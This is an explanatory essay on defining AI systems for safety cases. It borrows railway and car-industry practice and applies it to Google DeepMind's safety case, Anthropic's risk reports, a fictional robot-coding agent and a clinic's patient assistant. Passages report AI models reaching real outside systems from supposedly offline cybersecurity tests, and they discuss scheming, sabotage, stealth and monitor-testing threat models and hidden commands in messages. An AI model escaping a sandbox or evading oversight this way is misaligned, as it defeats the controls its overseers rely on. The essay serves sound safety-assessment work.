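Google DeepMind tested only one of the eleven components, the language model. This weakens the second premise, because other components can supply an ability that the language model lacks. For example, an agent with a memory can gradually collect information about the company from ordinary tasks, even if the model is poor at working out its surroundings in a single test. Agent software can also link steps that look harmless individually.

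The reviewers reached these conclusions by reasoning from their diagram, without testing them on Gemini. The conclusions give a good reason to test the whole system, but they do not show that it would have failed. A railway assessor would raise much the same objection as the reviewers if a company cited radar tests as proof that a level crossing was safe.

The term "internal deployment" was just as unclear. The safety case discusses AI research and safety work, so the reviewers inferred that Google DeepMind's staff might use the model. But "internal" could also cover all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. An agent that edits code for a research experiment can do far less damage than one that edits an operating system with billions of users.

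To judge how rigorous the case needed to be, Barrett and colleagues used the three factors behind an ASIL. They rated severity high and controllability uncertain. Exposure depended on what "internal" meant, and could be high if all of Google used the model. They did not calculate a grade, but the car industry's formula shows how much the missing definition could matter. With the worst severity and controllability, the lowest exposure class gives 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, or ASIL A, and the highest gives 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, or ASIL D. ISO designed these classes for cars, so the grades are only an illustration.

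The review also challenges the first premise. The safety case argues that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone.
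- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

The second loss is below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. The first is a better counterexample because nobody at CrowdStrike had to hide anything to cause a very large loss. The company's software already had privileged access to millions of computers, which a list of interfaces would record but a test of stealth would miss.

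On the second premise, the reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack this ability in deployment.

### What the reviewers recommend

Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers obtain the following from a developer:

- the decision that the safety case supports, and the risks it covers
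- a definition of the harm that the developer claims to prevent
- a description of the system, including everything around the language model
- a description of its environment, including who will use it and who will oversee them
- the period for which the case is valid
- the hazard analysis and the safety requirements that came from it

The period of validity is a particular problem for an argument that a model lacks an ability such as planning or awareness of context, because these abilities make a model more useful and developers are always trying to improve them. Google DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors within four months. The reviewers want the case to specify what would end its validity, such as a model update or a change in the scope of deployment.

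They accept that developers have to keep some details confidential, and suggest giving trusted reviewers controlled access to those details. They also acknowledge that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases.

Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on the review, part of it reconstructing descriptions that Google DeepMind had not published. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. Writing the definition first would therefore have saved time even if the conclusions had stayed the same.

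### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. Under Annex XI, providers must describe the model's intended tasks, the kinds of AI system that can include it, its acceptable uses, its architecture, its input and output formats, its training process and the tools needed to integrate it. If a model poses "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, the provider must also describe its evaluations, its adversarial testing and, where applicable, how the software components fit together.

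Annex XI covers the objective and many of the elements in a railway system definition, but it has no entry for the operating environment or for the assumptions that limit a risk assessment. Annex XII covers interfaces in more detail. It lists what a provider must tell companies that build on its model, including how the model interacts with outside hardware and software.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to a system definition. It is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Before putting such a model on the market, a provider that has signed the chapter sends the EU's AI Office a model report, which includes:

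- what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what its tools and access allow
- how people have used it and how the provider expects them to use it, including to develop or oversee other models
- the versions on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ
- why the provider considers the risks acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold

The last point resembles the expiry conditions that Barrett and colleagues wanted. The provider must also update the report if it has grounds to think the report's reasoning no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained access to more tools. A thorough model report could therefore contain most of a system definition, although the public may see only a summary. These duties depend on a model reaching the market, so they may not apply to one that a company keeps for its own staff.

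American guidance is less formal. Ziosi and colleagues describe a framework in which NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations to specify why they are developing a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting will matter. They conclude that developers try to record intended uses and limitations in their own documents, such as system cards, but do so unevenly, and that most do not list possible misuses systematically.

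### Anthropic's system cards and risk reports

Anthropic publishes information about scope in system cards and risk reports. It releases a system card with each new model. A risk report covers all the company's models, and in its February 2026 report Anthropic said it expected to publish one every three to six months.

Anthropic released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply to use Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes the new system card's update on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning a change from earlier assessments.

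Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows that one risk judgement can involve several versions of a model. Anthropic tested Fable to learn what ordinary users would experience, and Mythos to measure the underlying capabilities. In expert trials on biological and chemical weapons, participants generally used an earlier "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals could have made the model look less capable than it was.

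Using the least restricted version makes sense for testing what a model could do in the worst case, but readers have to keep track of which version produced each result. The card's summary of findings states that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final version of Mythos 5.1. If that section includes the weapons trials, the statement conflicts with the fuller account two pages later.

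Results also depend on the deployment. When Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, its chat service, the service's safety instructions improved how the model handled harmful requests. A customer whose product uses different instructions can't assume the same improvement. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September, reports tests of coding and computer use without the extra safeguards the company applies in production.

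For misalignment, the Mythos 5.1 card defines the threat partly by how people use the model. The threat model concerns AI systems that:

- people rely on heavily
- have extensive access to sensitive assets
- can act autonomously towards a goal, at least to a moderate degree, and hide what they are doing

The first two conditions describe a deployment, so the same model could meet them inside a company and not in a student's chat window.

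Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats internal and external use separately. It claims that catastrophic harm is less likely from external use than from internal use. It also covers unreleased models, including one called Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Covering it makes sense because a model can affect a company's code and security even if it is never sold.

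The August report describes the company's models and actions as of 15 July 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz considers the month before publication quite a long time at the present pace of development. Mythos 5.2 was released 117 days after 15 July. The system cards published in between update the assessment one model at a time, so readers must combine several documents to find the current scope. As in an ISO 26262 impact analysis, a change in how a model is used can matter even when the model barely changes.

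Anthropic has also had to correct its statements of scope. Three days after publishing *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on the model Mythos Preview, it clarified that some passages covered only alignment failures similar to those found in that model, not all future ones. It also clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one component of the monitoring system, though an important one. Without this second correction, a reader could have assumed that the whole system had been tested.

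Two named configurations may not cover every way a company uses its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that contractors' chats ran without those filters for eleven months. Most of the 133 million chats presumably had nothing to do with biology, so the total is a poor measure of risk. Still, anyone who listed the filters as an existing safety measure for all of Anthropic's deployments would have been wrong.

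Outside reviewers may have trouble finding this kind of error. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed part of the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Reviewers who have only a report can check whether its scope is clear and consistent, but they would need access to records or people to find out whether that scope matches what the company's staff and contractors do.

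### A boundary that was not there

According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached outside systems during an evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's models gained access to real systems from tests that were supposed to be offline.

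In a railway system definition, "the test has no internet connection" would be an assumption that limits the risk assessment. Developers normally run cybersecurity tests without the released model's safeguards, and this assumption makes that much easier to justify because the model should not be able to reach anyone else's computer. When the assumption failed, there was less protection than in an ordinary deployment.

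Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. An assessment should be revised like this when an assumption turns out to be false. Checking the connection before the tests would have been better, and a written assumption with a named person responsible for it would have given somebody a reason to check.

### The railway headings applied to two developers

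The table applies the seven headings of a railway system definition to Google DeepMind's safety case, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, and to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card and August risk report.

| Heading | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | **Partly stated:** internal deployment, apparently including AI research and safety work | **Partly stated:** general use for Fable, apart from prohibited and blocked uses; specialist use by vetted organisations for Mythos |
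| Functions and elements | **Partly stated:** threat models cover sabotage of code, research and decisions, but the parts of the "AI model" are unclear | **Partly stated:** one set of model weights with two sets of safeguards; customers add software of their own |
| Boundary | **Absent:** could be the language model, the agent or the whole arrangement of people and software | **Partly stated:** separates internal from external use, but the edge of an external system depends on the customer |
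| Interfaces | **Absent:** no definition of access to tools, the internet or internal systems | **Partly stated:** tests cover coding, computer use and browser use; customers can connect other tools |
| Environment | **Partly stated:** "internal", without specifying the teams or how much of Google | **Partly stated:** heavy reliance and access to sensitive assets, as general conditions |
| Existing safety measures | **Partly stated:** oversight like that of human employees, without operational details | **Stated:** filters, access controls, monitoring, sandboxes and reviews of code changes |
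| Assumptions | **Partly stated:** applies to immediate successors within four months; the company lists some possible objections | **Stated:** claims about the models' covert abilities, known limitations and a coverage date |

The comparison favours Anthropic because a long report on a company's whole range of models has more room for such details than a research paper about one argument. "Stated" also means only that the information is given, so a test described as offline may not have been.

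Google DeepMind could have filled in its two "absent" entries, since it controlled both the model and the deployment. Anthropic could not on its own complete its entries for external use, because its customers would have to describe their own deployments.

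## A definition written out for one deployment of a general-purpose model

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment for a fictional customer, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent that uses Gemini 2.5 to write software for its robots. One of the paper's authors had led the external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, and the new team tried to find out whether a customer could reuse that safety case.

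### RobotCorp's coding agent

Barrett and colleagues want a description to state what is inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change while the safety claim lasts. RobotCorp's entries come to roughly this:

| Part of the description | RobotCorp's entry |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp has set it up, with the company's agent software and permissions; checks on the code; protections on the robots in case bad code gets through; monitoring of the company's other systems |
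| Relied on but not assured | Gemini 2.5 as Google supplies it; the internet; RobotCorp's corporate functions; laws and regulators; the person making the decision |
| Left to other safety cases | Human misuse; the agent's honest mistakes |
| Permitted changes | New model versions, agent software or permissions during the three months of the claim, after revalidation |

Gemini appears in two rows because RobotCorp is responsible for the model as configured, but not for the product Google sells. A team developing a steering system has the same division of responsibility for a microcontroller it bought.

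Misuse and mistakes still count towards RobotCorp's overall claim, which is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, over the working life of the robots. The team divided the allowance between human malice, honest mistakes and scheming, in that order:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

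The paper develops only the scheming part, so three quarters of the allowance depends on safety cases that nobody has written. The description records the split, so a reader can at least see this. Barrett and colleagues also compared their work with British guidance on untrustworthy employees and noticed that they had left out the possibility of an agent helping an outsider get into the company's systems. They concede that a real team that left misuse to another safety case might be concentrating on the wrong risks.

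The description treats the model version, agent software and permissions as one configuration. If any of them changes, the agent may propose code but cannot merge it into the product until the new configuration passes validation. The team admits that an agent could become more capable without triggering a new check, because it can accumulate context and get used to its reviewers while the configuration stays the same.

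The boundary changed considerably during the 12-week trial. RobotCorp first wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company, but the team could not make a case for that. The team then restricted the agent to product development but widened the system to include the development process and the robots' surroundings, which gave it more places to stop bad code. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for the work on controls. Most of the evidence is still marked "to be gathered", so the example is useful as a description but provides little evidence about whether such an agent would be safe.

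### An assistant for a clinic

Unlike RobotCorp's description, the definition below lists functions for analysts to work through. It also fills in all seven headings from the railway regulation. The clinic it describes and the numbers it uses are invented. The clinic has 20 doctors and a small IT team, and it wants an assistant to answer the messages that patients send through its website. The assistant would use a general-purpose model that the clinic pays to access through an API.

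Amazon's telephone agents for clinics already do similar work. According to Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, they can now book an appointment, take a repeat prescription request and answer a question about parking in one call. Amazon says that the agents do not give clinical advice and that they pass urgent calls to staff.

| Heading | The clinic's entry |
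|---|---|
| Objective | Answer routine messages within five minutes at any hour, and free the receptionists for other work. The assistant does not give medical advice |
| Functions and elements | Six functions, listed below; the model, its instructions, the software that connects it to other systems, two receptionists, a duty nurse, an IT manager, the patients |
| Boundary | The elements above are inside. The records system, the calendar program, the website's login and the developer's servers are outside |
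| Interfaces | Messages and extracts from records come in; replies, calendar changes and alerts to the nurse's phone go out; text passes to and from the developer's servers |
| Environment | 200 messages a day, most of them on Monday mornings; some patients write in a second language; the nurse is on duty from 8:00 to 18:30 |
| Existing safety measures | A receptionist reads every message within two working hours; the website tells patients to phone for an ambulance in an emergency |
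| Assumptions | The login identifies the account holder; records are up to date; the nurse responds to an alert within ten minutes; the developer gives notice before changing the model |

Comparing the rows reveals a hazard before anyone applies a hazard analysis method. The assistant answers "at any hour", but the nurse goes home at 18:30. If a patient described a stroke at two in the morning, the assistant would reply promptly and politely, but nobody would be there to hear the alert on the phone. The clinic could pay for a night nurse, or the assistant could tell every patient who writes after hours that nobody will read the message until morning.

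The entry for existing safety measures describes the clinic before it deploys the assistant. Deployment will remove the first measure listed. If the receptionists also notice when a regular correspondent suddenly sounds confused, the clinic should record this too, because nobody has asked the assistant to do it.

### Six functions and seven guidewords

The assistant has six functions:

1. Answer practical questions, such as how to prepare for a blood test.
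2. Work out whose record a message concerns.
3. Find facts in that record, such as the date of the next check-up.
4. Book, move and cancel appointments.
5. Recognise urgent messages and alert the duty nurse.
6. Send other medical questions to staff with a short summary.

With the seven guidewords from the lane-centring study, that makes 6 × 7 = 42 combinations. There is a precedent for doing this with a medical assistant. *MATRIX* (2025), a method for testing systems that talk to patients, drew its list of hazardous failures partly from SHARD, a guideword technique for software. The fifth function gives these results:

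| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The assistant sends no alert | A patient with chest pain waits until the next day |
| More than intended | It sends 40 alerts a day | The nurse starts to skim them |
| Less than intended | It reports an hour of chest pain as "some discomfort" | The nurse deals with it last |
| Intermittent | It recognises an emergency in one wording and misses it in another | Patients' safety depends on their phrasing |
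| Incorrect direction | It reassures the patient and offers an appointment next week | The patient stops looking for help |
| Not requested | It suggests a painkiller while the patient waits | The drug reacts badly with another medicine |
| Locked function | It keeps treating a conversation as routine after the patient adds a new symptom | The alert comes late or never |

The intermittent failure has happened with real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain to a model in very similar words. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain.

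For the second function, "incorrect direction" means opening the wrong record, which could easily happen when a parent writes from a teenager's account. "Locked function" is just as bad, because the assistant could stay in one patient's record while answering the next patient.

Calendar malfunctions are less dramatic but could still hurt someone. Under the guideword "more than intended", a patient asks to cancel Thursday's appointment and the assistant cancels all of the patient's appointments, including a scan to check whether a cancer has returned.

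Replies to patients can also go wrong in several ways at once. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study that used 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. AI-written replies often ran too long (more than intended), left out follow-up questions (less than intended) and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Doctors were supposed to correct those drafts before sending them, but this clinic's assistant writes to patients directly.

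### Unrequested actions and unrequested words

In the lane-centring study, "not requested" had one meaning for the steering calculation: it calculated a turn when the car was already on its path. The calendar function is nearly as simple, because the calendar program accepts three commands from the assistant. The analysts can therefore list every unrequested action by type, as a booking, a move or a cancellation.

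A reply can contain anything, including content that belongs to none of the six functions. If a patient asks about parking and mentions a cough, the model might add that it sounds like bronchitis. It might also tell someone to stop taking a tablet before a blood test, mistranslate a hospital letter, or help draft an angry complaint about a doctor. The 42 combinations therefore count only the cells in a table, and an analyst could keep adding examples to one column indefinitely.

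Starting from losses, as Mylius did with STPA, helps with this. The loss "a patient is harmed by acting on a reply" covers the bronchitis and the tablet even if no one thought of either. But the analysts still need to know what the model can say before they can judge how likely the loss is or which controls might prevent it.

RobotCorp's team had the same problem, because nobody can list everything a coding agent might do. The team limited how severe the harm from any failure could be, for instance with physical limits on the robots that no software can override. The nearest equivalent at the clinic would be for the assistant to answer anything medical with a fixed acknowledgement written by a doctor. That would prevent most unrequested advice, but the software might fail to recognise a message as medical, for example when a patient mentions a cough in a question about parking.

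### Five more entries

The seven railway headings leave out some facts that the clinic's analysts need. These could go under existing headings, but separate entries make them harder to forget.

| Extra entry | Why the analysts need it | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities beyond the listed functions | They determine what "not requested" could mean | Can interpret test results, suggest diagnoses and doses, translate, write letters and write code |
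| Permissions | They limit which of those abilities can affect anything besides the reply | Can read one patient's record at a time; can book, move and cancel that patient's appointments; cannot prescribe, send email or use the web |
| Exact model version and instructions | A test result applies to one configuration | The developer's dated version; instructions, version 14; connecting software, version 3.2; no memory between conversations |
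| Who may change these | Someone can alter the behaviour without touching the clinic's equipment | The developer can withdraw the version; the IT manager can edit instructions and permissions after a doctor agrees |
| Foreseeable misuse | The model will often try to help with requests outside its purpose | Patients ask for a diagnosis; a former partner logs in to find out about an appointment; someone hides commands to the model in a message |

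The permissions entry should also record how the clinic enforces each limit. If the connecting software has no command for prescribing, the assistant cannot prescribe. An instruction such as "do not discuss test results" does not enforce a limit in this way, because the model may not follow it. Barrett and colleagues list the same weakness in RobotCorp's case, where only company policy keeps the agent away from the safety case itself.

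The misuse entry covers deliberate abuse, which ISO 21448 leaves to other standards. A carmaker has a separate standard for cyberattacks and usually a separate team, but if the clinic left the former partner out of this definition, probably no one else would consider him.

Khlaaf's operational domain for AI only partly overlaps with these entries. The clinic could use her categories as a reminder to consider patients who write in a second language and the confidentiality of patient records. She also lists maintenance as a route to harm. But she has no separate category for permissions or for who may edit the instructions, probably because she designed the domain to describe where people use a system and how harm arises there.

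### Safeguards present or absent

The clinic also plans to install a filter, ordinary software that sends any message containing a phrase such as "chest pain" straight to the nurse. The analysts have to decide whether the definition describes the assistant with or without the filter. Car analysts leave out an item's own safety mechanisms when they rate a hazard, while railway analysts count the measures already in place.

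Suppose that one message in 100 is urgent, and that the model fails to recognise one urgent message in 100. With 200 messages a day, the clinic should expect this many missed emergencies:

200 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.02 per day, or one every 50 days

If the filter catches nine out of ten of those, the clinic misses one every 500 days. This figure is a better estimate of what patients will experience than the rate without the filter, but it is a poor basis for deciding how carefully to build the filter, because it is so low only because of the filter. It may also be optimistic, since both the model and a list of phrases could easily miss a message such as "my arm has gone funny and I feel wrong".

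Under the definition, the analysts therefore treat new safeguards as absent when they rate each hazard and as present when they estimate the remaining risk. They treat the website's advice to phone for an ambulance as present in both steps, because it predates the change and will stay. They treat the receptionist's reading of every message as absent in both steps.

Safeguards inside the model don't fit this scheme. A model may avoid recommending doses because its developer trained it to, and the clinic cannot remove that training to see what the model would do without it. It seems safest to treat this avoidance as part of the model's observed behaviour, and to count it as a safeguard only if the developer commits to keeping it.

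### Three places to draw the boundary

The clinic included its staff and patients within the system boundary. It could have included only the model, or only the model and its tools, and found different hazards.

| Boundary | Hazards the analysts would find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | False statements about medicines; contradictory advice on similar messages | Anything involving records, appointments or people |
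| The model with its instructions, software and permissions | A reply based on the wrong record; a wrong cancellation; a hidden command that changes a booking | Symptoms that patients leave out; alerts that nobody reads |
| The whole service, with staff and patients | All of the above, plus patients misunderstanding replies, nurses skimming alerts and nobody being on duty at night | Failures elsewhere, such as a hospital losing a referral |

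A patient who has a blood test and a scan on Thursday writes "I don't need the Thursday one any more", meaning the blood test. If the definition covers only the model, the hazard is that it misreads an ambiguous sentence. If the definition includes the model's tools, the hazard is that the assistant cancels the scan. A wider definition also includes the clinic's reminders. Cancelling the scan stops its reminder, so neither the patient nor the receptionist finds out about the mistake.

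Bean and colleagues measured how much can go wrong between the narrowest boundary and the widest. They gave 1,298 people in Britain imaginary medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

| Who was answering | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
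|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The models, in conversation with participants | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participants, after the conversation | Fewer than 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people with a model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and participants often ignored correct suggestions. An analysis of the model alone would have missed most of this.

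The fifth function needs the kind of detail that the study's participants left out, although the study differs from the clinic's deployment. Its models, which included GPT-4o, are old now, and newer ones may ask better questions. Its participants were not ill, and the clinic does not want its assistant to diagnose anyone.

Having a second model play the patients may not reveal these problems either. *MATRIX* does this, and its team checked the simulated patients' realism with experts and members of the public. But when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the results were better than those from real people and only weakly related to them. The clinic would probably learn more from a small trial with actual patients.

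The boundary also affects how the analysis treats staff. In the European Commission's railway regulation, a protective measure outside the system is a "barrier". If the clinic draws its boundary around the model and tools, a nurse who approves replies is a barrier, and the analysts may assume that she catches errors. If the boundary includes her, they have to consider how she might fail.

She might fail quite often. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which 20 doctors handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to address the errors adequately, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

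Khlaaf lists nine roles that a person can have in overseeing AI, from correcting its output to being a "warm body", and warns that leaving the role vague hides the risks of relying on it. In this clinic's definition, "the nurse corrects errors in the reply before the patient sees it" would be a better entry than "human in the loop", and would prompt somebody to ask how many replies she has to read in an hour.

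The widest boundary is the right one for the clinic's own analysis, though it takes the most work and includes people whose behaviour nobody can specify. The narrower analyses remain useful because the developer can study the model once for all its customers and the IT team can study the tools, much as the radar's manufacturer studies the radar before the crossing team considers the schoolchildren.

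### Changes that reopen the definition

The clinic can borrow RobotCorp's rule for most changes. When part of the configuration changes, the assistant loses permission to send replies and change the calendar until the new configuration passes the clinic's tests. In the meantime, it may still draft replies and suggest bookings for a receptionist to approve. Since people tend to approve faulty drafts, the clinic should keep this period short.

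| Change | Entries to revise | What the clinic has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Version, other abilities | All the tests |
| The IT manager rewrites the instructions | Instructions | Tests of every function, since the wording of one instruction can affect how the model follows others |
| The clinic adds repeat prescriptions | Functions, permissions, interfaces | Seven new guideword combinations, and any hazards shared with the old functions |
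| Another application connects to the assistant | Interfaces, permissions, misuse | An analysis of what the assistant can now read or change |
| The nurse's shift ends at 17:00 | Environment, assumptions | The analysis of urgent messages |
| Patients' own AI agents start writing to the clinic | Environment, interfaces, misuse | The analysis of identity and of bookings |

Changes like these are common. Temple Health, a hospital group in Philadelphia, began using Amazon's agents in June 2026 to check callers' identities, and Kayser reports that the group already plans to add prescriptions and password resets. An Amazon director advises customers to "start narrow and prove it out" before expanding. This is good advice if customers reopen the hazard analysis each time they expand. Otherwise they will end up relying on evidence from identity checks to support an agent that handles prescriptions.

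New connections are also becoming easier to make. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that Epic, which makes medical records software, now lets its AI agents find information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications. A clinic could gain an interface this way without buying or installing a new assistant.

The change in the last row of the table can happen without any decision by the clinic. Bruce (2026), in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*, quotes the chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, an American hospital group, as saying that health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own. If the clinic does neither, an agent might book six appointments to see which one suits its owner best. The definition assumed that a person was typing, and the configuration would look the same if an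 agent were typing instead.

Someone therefore has to review the environment and assumptions on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, even if nobody has changed anything. The clinic removed one source of gradual change by giving the assistant no memory between conversations. It still has to watch for small edits adding up, which the railway regulation covers in its additionality criterion. After ten harmless edits to the instructions, the IT manager should compare the tenth version with the last one the analysts studied in full, not just with the ninth.

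Correcting the opening hours need not reopen the definition or the hazard analysis if the hours are in a separate list that the assistant looks up. If they are in the instructions, even this correction creates a new version of the instructions.

### What only the developer can tell the clinic

The IT team can check permissions by trying forbidden commands, and can check the alerts by sending test messages to the nurse's phone. It has no way to establish some of the other entries by itself:

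- whether the dated version always refers to the same model with the same safeguards
- what else the model can do when somebody skilled tries to draw it out
- known ways of manipulating the model with hidden commands
- how often it fails in rare but serious cases
- what the developer does with patients' messages, and how much notice it will give before withdrawing the version

The clinic receives too few urgent messages to measure failure rates itself. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n messages would be (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. At two urgent messages a day, the clinic would need just over four years without a failure, and no model version is likely to last that long. A developer can run 3,000 tests in an afternoon, but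 the clinic would still have to judge whether the test messages resembled those from its own patients.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a model's developer supply application conditions like those for railway equipment, an analysis of how the model fails and how people can attack it, and test results tied to an identified configuration. They say frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases that customers can use in this way.

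The Google DeepMind case was a poor substitute, even for RobotCorp. It covered use inside Google, and a customer who buys the model does not get Google's oversight of its staff and systems. The reviewers assumed a threshold for severe harm of $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit for losses, and nobody had resolved the objections to the argument. The case would help the clinic even less, because the clinic is trying to prevent harm to individual patients.

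The railway regulation requires the proposer to ensure that its suppliers' risks are managed, and suggests using contracts to bring suppliers into the process. An infrastructure manager that buys signalling for a whole country can insist on such a contract. A clinic with 20 doctors probably cannot get one from a large AI company, though a hospital group or a national health service might.

If the developer will not answer, the clinic should record the missing fact as an assumption, assign someone to monitor it, and arrange the service so that little harm results if the assumption is wrong. For example, without a reliable failure rate for urgent messages, the clinic could have a receptionist keep reading every message, though it would then save less time than it had hoped.
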